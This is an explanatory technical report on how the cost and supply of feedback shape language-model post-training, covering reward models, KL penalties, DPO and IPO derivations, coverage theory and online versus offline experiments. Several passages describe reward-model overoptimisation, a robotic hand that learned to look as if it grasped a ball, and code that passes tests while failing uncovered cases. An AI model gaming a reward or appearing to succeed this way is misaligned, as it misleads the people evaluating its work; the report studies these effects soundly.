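# How the supply of feedback changes which training algorithms work best

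## What feedback costs and how models are trained on it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it with feedback on what it writes, so that it answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems as they want. The feedback may come from a person who picks the better of two answers, another model that grades answers, or a program that compares an answer with a known solution. The price of a judgement can differ a thousandfold between these sources, and a training method that works well with one supply of feedback can do badly with another.

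A user gives the model a text prompt, and the model returns a text response. Researchers call the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, because it assigns a probability to every response it might write. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine those probabilities.

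Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. A newly pretrained model needs this step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. When the pretrained version is asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated text about state governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

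Imitation requires someone to write a good response. Most people find it easier to tell a good response from a bad one than to write one, so the next stage usually relies on comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and that choice is a pairwise label. The label only shows which response the labeller preferred, so both may be wrong.

### From labels to a trained policy

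To learn from such choices, researchers need a model of how people make them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden number r, its reward, and sets the chance that response a beats response b at

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If a has reward 2 and b has reward 1, a wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. If the gap between the rewards were 3, a would win about 95% of the time. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it.

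A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden numbers. Developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. They then train it on labelled pairs to reduce the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected). In the example above, a label in favour of a gives a loss of 0.31, because the model already assigned a higher reward to a. A label in favour of b gives a loss of 1.31 and pushes the two rewards towards each other. Developers commonly pass through the data only once, since reward models overfit easily. The trained model can score any response, but its estimates are least reliable for kinds of response that no labeller saw.

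The obvious next step would be to train the policy to get the highest reward it can. Developers hold it back, because the reward model is only an estimate and because the starting model has abilities they want to keep. They call the starting model the reference policy and measure the drift away from it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of

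log (probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy).

Suppose only responses a and b are possible, the reference policy gives them 20% and 80%, and the new policy gives them 65% and 35%. The divergence is 0.65 × log(0.65/0.20) + 0.35 × log(0.35/0.80), or about 0.48 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

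The standard training objective combines the two quantities:

expected reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of drifting. This objective has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β over responses from the new policy π, with π_ref as the reference policy. Now define

π*(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(r(response)/β) / Z,

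where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise equals the KL divergence from π to π*, minus log Z. The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the best policy.

In the two-response example, with rewards of 2 and 1, setting β = 1 raises the share of response a from 20% to 40%. Lowering β to 0.5 raises it to 65%, and lowering β to 0.1 raises it above 99.9%. Because the reward term is multiplied by the reference probability, a response to which the reference policy gives no probability still gets none, however high its reward, and a very rare response needs a large reward to become common. Researchers use "coverage" to mean how much probability the reference policy, or a dataset, gives to the responses that a good policy would produce.

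Nobody can compute π* directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning approaches it by trial and error. The model writes a batch of responses, and a reward model or some other grader scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with a baseline, such as the batch average, and changes the parameters to make responses above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable, in proportion to the gap. A KL penalty subtracted from the reward keeps the policy near the reference. The updated model then writes another batch, and the cycle repeats. Algorithms differ in how they set the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another model to predict it, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) calculates it from the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

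Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for π* so that the policy can learn straight from comparisons, without a reward model or sampling.

### Labels, scores and responses

A policy-gradient run needs a number for every response the model writes, and according to Lambert, such runs last thousands or even millions of batches. People cannot judge responses that fast, so developers use a stand-in to produce the numbers. In this report, a label is a judgement from the source the developer wants to satisfy, such as a user or a medical expert. A score is a number from a cheap stand-in for that source, such as a reward model or a second language model prompted to act as a judge.

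When researchers call feedback cheap, they may mean that labels are cheap, or only that scores from a reward model are. Labels and scores tend to have different kinds of error. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, and AI-generated preference data as biased but not very noisy. When ten people compare the same two responses, their mistakes partly differ and tend to cancel out. A reward model repeats the same mistakes however many times it is called, so a policy trained on its scores is rewarded for producing responses that the model overrates. The score can then keep rising while quality by the original standard falls, which is called overoptimisation.

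*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts prices on a similar hierarchy and asks how to divide a fixed budget. AI-generated guesses are free, a human choice between two guesses costs 1, and the true answer, which also settles the choice, costs some ρ greater than 1. Whether human choices are worth buying depends on their price and on how much they add. But some true answers are needed, because without them the estimate does not converge to the right value, however many guesses and choices there are. The paper estimates a statistical quantity, such as how hedged wording relates to politeness, so the result does not carry over directly to training a policy.

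Generated responses are a third limited resource, separate from labels and scores, because running the model takes computing power, especially for long responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that getting more out of each label can require generating more responses. They study datasets in which a judge picks the best of N responses and the developer pairs it with one of the rest. A large N makes each pair more clear-cut, so each label is more useful, but it uses more responses per pair and leaves middling responses rarely compared. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generation is the bottleneck. This recommendation is based on counting each choice as one label regardless of N, which suits an automatic judge better than a person who has to read all N responses.

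### What each kind of feedback costs

Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and calls a data contract of about $500,000 small. Reading time accounts for much of this. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to make a plain choice between two responses. At the £9 (about $12) an hour that online annotators earned in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), seven minutes costs $1.40. Labels in that second study cost only 8.3 cents each, which pays for roughly 25 seconds of work, because annotators were checking short TikTok comments for hate speech.

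For experts, too, the time per judgement matters as much as the wage. In *LexPilot* (2026), a study of legal advice in China, two experts with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour, while undergraduates earned $7. Each expert checked 800 client questions for missing information in 15 hours, which works out to 28 cents a question. South Korean legal experts in *KoBLEX* (2025) received about $75 for revising or evaluating 80 question-and-answer items, or 94 cents each. The largest of these studies, *Eye of Judgement* (2025), covers Russian-language models. Its experts spent 24,447 hours on 467,751 judgements, at a cost of $262,316, or 56 cents per judgement. Each judgement covered only one criterion, though, and several experts rated each text on many criteria, so each of the 11,500 texts cost about $23. Specialists in countries with higher wages would presumably cost much more.

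An AI judgement usually costs a fraction of a cent, but the price depends on the model and on how much it reads and writes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost a tenth of a cent per label for the TikTok comments, about one eightieth of the human price. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates costs for a task in which an AI annotator handles about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per example. A model on the researchers' own machines would cost at most a quarter of a cent per example, and GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive commercial model, about 36 cents. Three crowdworkers together cost 41 pence per example. So a strong AI judge that reasons at length can cost nearly as much as people do, while a reward model, which reads the response once and outputs a number, is among the cheapest options.

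A program check needs no annotator or judging model, so it has no per-item price like theirs. Matching a final answer against a stored one takes almost no computing, but running a long test suite on software can take a lot. The larger expense is writing the problem with its answer or tests. Checks also cover only what a program can define. One of Lambert's examples is a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can verify the first letters, but not the poem's quality.

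Human labels are also slow to arrive. Lambert describes a typical contract in which data is delivered weekly over six weeks, and work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding is booked weeks ahead. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that, partly for this reason, teams often choose all their comparisons in advance and send them out as a batch. By the time the labels come back, the model that wrote the responses may be out of date.

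### Four supplies of feedback

Developers mostly face one of four situations. In the simplest, a team has a fixed set of labels, perhaps a few thousand expert comparisons, and no reliable way to score what the model writes afterwards. It can train on those comparisons with a method such as DPO.

More often a team has few labels and many scores. It fits a reward model to its comparisons and can then query that model as often as it likes, either during reinforcement learning or in best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton generated 100,000 comparisons in total, but one of their best-of-n tests required up to 60,000 scores for a single prompt. These scores contain no information about the labellers beyond what was in the comparisons.

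Some teams can buy new labels throughout training. They sample responses from the current model, have people compare them, update the reward model or the policy, and repeat. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 such stages, according to Lambert. Of the four situations, this situation is the only one in which the original source of the labels can judge the new kinds of response the model has learned to write.

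Finally, some tasks have a near-exact checker, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs with test suites. The checker's score is nearly as good as a label and costs almost nothing, so generated responses and suitable problems become the scarce resources. The score can still mislead, because a right answer can come from faulty reasoning and code can pass its tests but fail on a case they don't cover.

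The same AI judgement can be a score or a label, depending on the developer's target. If the developer wants to please human users and asks a language model to guess their preferences, the model's answers are scores. They are labels if the developer decides that the model's verdict is itself the target, as in a great many experiments.

### Experiments with a simulated human

To test whether a training method has actually improved a policy, researchers need labels for the finished policy as well as for the training data, and they need them again for every setting they try. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels are prohibitively expensive for this because the effects are often small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. They replaced the human with a large reward model and treated its output, called the gold reward, as the truth.

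Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. They used it to score pairs of responses from the policy and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these simulated labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. They could use the gold model at any point to measure how good the policy had really become. With human labellers, each measurement would have required another round of paid comparisons.

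*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with newer models: a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons, which at $1 each would have cost $300,000 before any evaluation. A variant of the design replaces the gold reward model with a prompted language model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, a judge model rates each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The researchers chose this method for scale, reproducibility and cost.

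The method is well suited to studying the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. In that case the human labels were wrong, an error the method can't reproduce because it treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition.

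They also warn that their gold and proxy models may be correlated, because both used the GPT-3 architecture and similar models may share errors that people would not make. If so, a proxy would match the gold reward more closely than it would match human judgement, and overoptimisation would look milder in the laboratory than it is in practice.

Simulated labels are also more consistent than labels from a group of people. A gold model gives each response one fixed score, so its preferences are never circular, and they don't change with fatigue or differ between labellers. Aouad and colleagues add noise to the labels in some experiments, but they draw it from the Bradley-Terry model, which reward-model training also assumes. Real disagreement between people may not follow that model.

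Direct comparisons with human feedback are scarcer, and their results are mixed. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a set of tools for testing training methods cheaply, compared its simulated annotators with only 13 crowdworkers. The simulated annotators agreed well with the human ones and shared some of their biases, including a preference for long answers and lists. But the paper found that different training settings worked best for simulated and human feedback.

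## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Teams with a fixed set of comparisons usually use DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It needs the least feedback of the commonly used methods, because the original labels are enough for the whole run.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the best policy under the standard objective:

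π*(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(r(response)/β) / Z.

Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula the other way, to find the reward under which a given policy would be the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(response) = β log(π*(response) / π_ref(response)) + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the reward gap, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

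r(a) − r(b) = β × [log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π*(b)/π_ref(b))].

We can check this with the two-response example from the previous section. With rewards of 2 and 1 and β = 0.5, the best policy raised the probability of response a from 20% to 65% and lowered that of response b from 80% to 35%. The two logarithms are 1.18 and −0.83. Their difference is 2.0, and multiplying it by β gives the reward gap of 1.

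Every policy therefore implies a set of reward gaps, and developers can fit those gaps to labels just as they would fit a reward model. Put the policy π that is being trained in place of π*, and call the bracketed quantity the margin:

m = log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)).

The DPO loss for one labelled pair is then

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−βm))).

This is the reward-model loss with βm as the reward gap. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so m is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, more strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

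Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy using a reference policy and a set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The program only calculates how probable the two responses are under the policy being trained and the reference policy. It doesn't need new responses, a reward model or further labelling. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book, Lambert writes that developers can calculate the reference probabilities once and store them, which halves peak memory use. He lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the many models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

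### The squared-error variant

For any one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. This would do little harm if many people labelled each pair, because conflicting labels, say 80% for a and 20% for b, would balance at a finite margin. With a single label per pair, the data look as if a always wins. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the best policy under DPO then gives b no probability, whatever the value of β, so β no longer limits drift. They argue that a separately trained reward model is less affected because developers regularise it, which stops its rewards from growing without limit.

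Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats a random response from the dataset. That probability can't exceed 1, so the ideal margin is finite. Each label enters the calculation twice, once as "chosen beats rejected" with a target margin of 1/β, and once reversed with a target of zero. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant,

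IPO loss = (m − 1/(2β))².

Suppose response *a* always beats response *b*, and the reference policy gives each a 50% probability. DPO moves the probability of *a* towards 100% for every β. IPO stops at 62% when β = 1 and at 99.3% when β = 0.1, so β again controls how far the policy drifts from the reference.

### A response that nobody compared

Both losses depend on the policy only through the margin, which involves only responses in the dataset. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each of them a third. Labellers compared only A and B, and A won. Here are two policies that training might produce:

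| Response | Reference | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.307 | 0.979 |

P and Q both make A 20 times as likely as B, so they have the same margin, log 20 or about 3.0, and the same DPO loss. They also have the same IPO loss. With β = 1/6 the target margin is exactly 3, so both are very close to the lowest possible loss. Yet Q produces C 98% of the time, and nobody has judged C. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example in which infinitely many policies share the lowest possible IPO loss.

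The objective that DPO is derived from would distinguish P from Q, since P has a KL divergence of 0.35 nats from the reference policy and Q has 0.99. But the KL divergence is an average over responses generated by the policy, and Q mostly generates C, which offline training never evaluates.

Real training runs tend to move toward Q. Lambert reports that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses usually both fall, with the rejected one falling further. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss permits this because it can decrease whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. *3D-Properties* (2024) attributes the pattern to the loss being more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the chosen one's. The sensitivities differ by a factor equal to the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 20 for policy P. Training therefore comes to concentrate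 on making B less likely, and A becomes less likely too because the two often share much of their wording. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the lost probability goes especially to other responses that already had high probability.

This drift is not always bad. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, and generated 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not among the 50, but DPO still raised its probability while lowering that of the preferred responses in the data. Online reinforcement learning did the same. This was possible because the responses shared features, so comparisons between seen responses also gave information about unseen ones. Moving towards C may be an improvement if C resembles A in the ways that made A win. Otherwise C could be better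 or worse, and the loss is the same in both cases.

### How much coverage each method needs

Response C lacks coverage in the example's dataset. Song and colleagues proved a theorem about how much coverage DPO and online reinforcement learning each require. They assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, so the only responses the data can never contain are those to which the reference policy assigns zero probability.

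Offline contrastive methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage by the reference policy to guarantee a good policy, while partial coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning. Global coverage means that, for every possible policy π and every response, the ratio π(response)/π_ref(response) stays below some constant. The reference policy must therefore give a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might generate. Partial coverage requires this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

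The proof for DPO uses three responses again. The reference policy covers A and B but gives C zero probability. Suppose the policy's implied rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the best policy's probabilities for A and B by exp(−0.1), or 0.905. The ratio of A to B is still correct, so the DPO loss doesn't change, but the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to C. Because the reference policy never produces C, the KL divergence is infinite and the standard objective is minus infinity, the worst possible value, even though the policy fits the data almost perfectly.

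Online reinforcement learning closes this gap by sampling responses from the policy and computing the KL penalty on those samples. If the reward model's outputs always lie between −R and R, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference, so the comparisons only need to cover policies within that bound. The reward model learns from the same fixed comparisons as DPO, so the advantage comes from new responses and bounded scores and requires no new labels.

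The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that the DPO loss allows a terrible policy, but not that gradient descent will find one. A language model also gives every text at least a tiny probability, so global coverage technically holds, but with a constant so large that the guarantee is useless. The constant for online training can also be large. Song and colleagues note that a policy with a modest KL divergence from the reference may still make some responses exponentially more likely.

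### Adding a penalty on fresh samples

If the missing KL penalty is the problem, developers could add it back without the rest of reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues do this in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). At each step, the program computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It also samples responses from the current policy, uses them to estimate the KL divergence, and adds that estimate to the loss with a weight λ. The samples need no labels or scores, because the KL divergence depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign. In the three-response example, the added term favours P over Q.

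HyPO outperformed DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries and human comparisons. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 50.5% for HyPO and 44.4% for DPO, and the KL divergence was 49 nats for HyPO and 69 for DPO. A model half the size showed a similar pattern.

The general chat experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. DPO raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The chat version of HyPO also penalized long responses, so the KL term may not account for all of HyPO's advantage.

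Sampling made training slower, with one pass through the chat data taking 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO on the same eight processors. HyPO also still did worse than full online reinforcement learning in summarisation. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain the whole difference, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new responses than the reward implied by a policy.

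### Choosing the loss and the data

A team that stays fully offline can still choose its loss. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, treat DPO, IPO and several relatives as one family, in which every method applies some loss function to the margin. They prove a bound on how far the trained policy can be from a benchmark, the policy that would fit the preferences best. When margins are large, the term that dominates the bound is

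(e^R / 2) × Kε / c.

Here ε is how far the loss is above its minimum, and R limits the size of the margins. K measures coverage, meaning how much the policy's errors can grow from the responses in the dataset to those the benchmark policy would write. In the three-response example, no finite K is large enough, because P and Q agree completely on A and B but disagree about C.

The remaining quantity, c, is the curvature of the loss near its minimum. When the loss is flat, a policy can be far from the benchmark and still have almost as low a loss. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but DPO's logistic loss flattens exponentially as the margin grows, so large margins worsen the bound in two ways.

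Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on TL;DR with both the logistic loss (DPO) and the squared loss (IPO), and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the starting policy. Both losses improved the summaries quickly at first. With DPO, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with IPO it stayed fairly stable. By the end, the average margin was 73 under DPO and 4.7 under IPO, and the DPO loss was about 3,000 times flatter. They also tried leaving the reference policy out of the margin, as some newer methods do, which made the IPO summaries slightly but consistently worse.

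The experiment agrees with the theory only in direction. With R at 73, e^R is above 10^31, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for DPO. The test also covered only one small model and one task. Still, it shows that DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model. Stopping early is the obvious precaution, but the training loss keeps falling during the collapse, so someone has to judge a few of the policy's own responses during training to know when to stop.

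The choice of data may matter more than the choice of loss. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref × (π_chosen / π_rejected)^(1/β).

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, two of the terms cancel, leaving π_chosen. The policy learns to imitate the chosen responses, and training does little to make it much better than they are. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, better chosen responses consistently improved the policy, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. A dataset of clear-cut comparisons between a poor response and a terrible one would therefore teach the policy little. Pan and colleagues also prove, for an idealised form of training,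 that DPO does nothing to raise the probability of an excellent response that is missing from the data.

### When offline training is enough

These weaknesses matter less if the data come from a model close to the one being trained. The comparisons then cover the responses that the policy is likely to produce, and *3D-Properties* reports that the fall in probabilities is much smaller. For teams using a public dataset, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first bringing the model closer to the data by fine-tuning it on the chosen responses, then using the result as the reference policy.

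Offline training also makes sense when the labels already exist, or when labellers take weeks to return a batch and training can't be paused that long. Lambert concludes from several comparisons that DPO and its variants perform only slightly worse than reinforcement learning. He adds that teams keep using them because they are simple and allow quick experiments with different data, which often matter more than the algorithm.

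Limited computing power can also be a reason to train on a fixed set of comparisons. *OffSeeker* (2026) concerns agents that research a question over many steps, for which online reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power. The researchers had a fine-tuned model attempt each task several times and scored the attempts. They paired the two best with the two worst and dropped any pair with equal scores. They then ran DPO on the remaining 21,000 or so pairs, with no further sampling or scoring.

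Online training may also offer little advantage when the feedback budget is very small. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), a study of protein-structure models, offline and online DPO performed about equally well with 100 evaluations, but online DPO performed much better with 500.

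## Sampling from the current model during training

Instead of running DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, a team can fit a reward model to them, generate new responses with the policy, and train the policy on the reward model's scores for those responses. This requires no new labels, yet the scored responses always come from the current policy. In most experiments this works better than training on the comparisons directly, though researchers disagree about why.

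The simplest version, online DPO, keeps the DPO loss and changes only where the responses come from. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model ranks them. The program treats the top response as chosen and the bottom one as rejected, takes a DPO step on that pair, and draws the next responses from the updated policy. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo et al., 2024) describes an early version that used a language model as the judge instead of a reward model. Because online and offline DPO share a loss, comparing them isolates the effect of fresh responses, whereas comparing DPO with policy-gradient reinforcement learning would change several things at once.

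### Why an advantage is puzzling

A program that learns a game by playing it gets new information from every move, because the game returns the true score. A reward model returns only an estimate based on the original labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, point out that the usual case for online learning doesn't apply to training with a reward model. If the labels limit what the model can learn, it isn't clear why new responses should help.

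*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes this using the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a dataset can't add to the information it holds about its source. Fitting a reward model can lose some of the information the comparisons hold about the labellers, and sampling from the policy can't recover it.

They also prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same policy. Suppose three out of four people prefer response a to response b, and the reference policy produces each response half the time. The reward gap that best fits these labels is log 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that response a is preferred. With β = 1, the best policy for that gap is three times as likely to produce response a as response b, so it produces response a 75% of the time. DPO fits the same gap through its margin and also arrives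 at 75%. The general proof assumes that optimisation is perfect and that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.

This seems to conflict with the coverage theorem of Song and colleagues, which favours online training, but that theorem assumes a reward model with bounded outputs. In the equivalence proof, the reward model can assign any reward that a policy could imply, including an enormous one for a response that nobody compared, so using a reward model gives no protection.

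A different theory explains why fresh responses help when they come with true labels. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that each update brings the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch of comparisons more informative. But their proof assumes an exact judge for every new pair, so it does not cover the case of fixed labels.

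### Testing five explanations

Tang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled comparison of the two approaches. Following the simulated-human design of Gao and colleagues, they used a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel four public datasets. These covered Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on these comparisons with the IPO loss. In the online runs, the same comparisons were first used to train a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters. The policy then wrote pairs of responses, the proxy picked the winner of each pair, and the policy trained on the results with the same loss.

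The researchers plotted each policy's win rate, as judged by the gold model, against its KL divergence from the starting policy. Comparing policies after equal numbers of steps could mislead, because a run with a higher learning rate or a weaker penalty drifts further from its starting point. On all four datasets the win rate rose and then fell, so both methods overoptimised. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better, and its peak was higher on every dataset, especially for summarisation and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the researchers pooled offline runs with many different settings but used a single setting for online training.

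Coverage might explain the gap, since an online run trains on responses from a series of improving policies, while an offline run trains only on the original dataset. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that the online run generated, together with the proxy's choices. Replaying the pairs in their original order would repeat the online run, since the starting policy, data and loss are the same, so they shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. This policy trained on the same responses as the online one but did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. Coverage alone therefore did not explain the gap. Performance dropped only when the pairs were heavily shuffled.

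Another possible explanation for offline training's weaker results is the quality of the responses in the original dataset. Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs written by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting policy. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that improving the preferred response in each pair does help. The results probably differ because both responses in Tang's pairs came from a policy far from the one being trained. When at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy, offline training worked much better.

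Online training might also benefit from a more accurate judge. A policy can judge two responses by picking the one with the larger implied reward. The proxy preference models were better judges than the offline policies, reaching 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. But a policy's accuracy as a judge did not predict how well it wrote. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and online policies slightly under half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, too, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated.

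The chosen responses lost probability in these experiments too, most of all in the offline runs, so an offline policy could classify a pair correctly while becoming less likely to write either response. Good classification of old responses is therefore weak evidence of what the policy will write. An online policy trains only on responses that it is currently likely to write, so each update directly changes its output. Its training data also keep changing, so it has little chance to become a good classifier of any fixed dataset.

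Tang and colleagues also tested whether the loss or the size of the policy explained the gap. When they used a loss that trains the policy only to imitate the preferred response, the gap remained except on the Chatbot Arena data. But training on the shuffled online data with this loss roughly matched online training, so coverage could account for most of the difference in this case. Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. Policies trained on the shuffled data caught up faster on two of three tasks, which suggests that coverage matters more for larger models.

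These results are consistent with the coverage theorem. In the shuffled experiment, the responses covered the path that the online policy had taken. The new policy saw them in a different order and could drift away from that path, to where neither the data nor the IPO loss would constrain it. The theorem concerns this kind of drift. But the experiment does rule out the simpler idea that a large and varied enough archive of responses can replace sampling from the current policy.

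### How fresh the responses must be

Drawing new responses at every step is inconvenient because the machines that generate text and those that update the model must wait for each other. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much delay is acceptable in training. They used a separate copy of the policy to write responses and refreshed it every s training steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when s = ∞, where the starting model writes all the responses. Values in between give semi-online training, in which the copy can write all the responses for the next s steps in parallel.

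All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one. The researchers paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped any problem on which the responses were all correct or all incorrect. For open-ended instructions, they took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The offline runs used the same checker or reward model as the others, so the DPO runs differed in the age of the responses but not in the source of the feedback. The researchers also ran GRPO, which learns from the whole group of responses to a prompt, with fully online sampling.

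The table shows percent accuracy on three mathematics tests, then results on two benchmarks of open-ended instructions, where an older version of GPT-4 judged the responses. AlpacaEval results are win rates adjusted for length, and Arena-Hard results are scores out of 100.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
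| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval but by only 5 on Math500. Training of any kind improved the mathematics results much less, however, and offline DPO achieved roughly half of the online gain on all five tests.

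Semi-online training recovered nearly all of the rest. In mathematics, a copy up to 100 steps old worked as well as a fresh one, within the margin of error. On open-ended instructions, refreshing every 10 steps gave 82% on AlpacaEval, against 83% for fully online training. Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable on these instructions, at least with the settings the researchers used. With only 1,000 prompts, 32 steps were a full pass through the data.

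Together with Tang's result on light shuffling, this suggests that responses must come from a recent policy, but not necessarily the current one. How recent depends on how quickly the policy changes, so a lag of the same number of steps may be safe in one setup but not in another. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than how recent the policy was. Online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval, while GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge (54.3 to 50.4).

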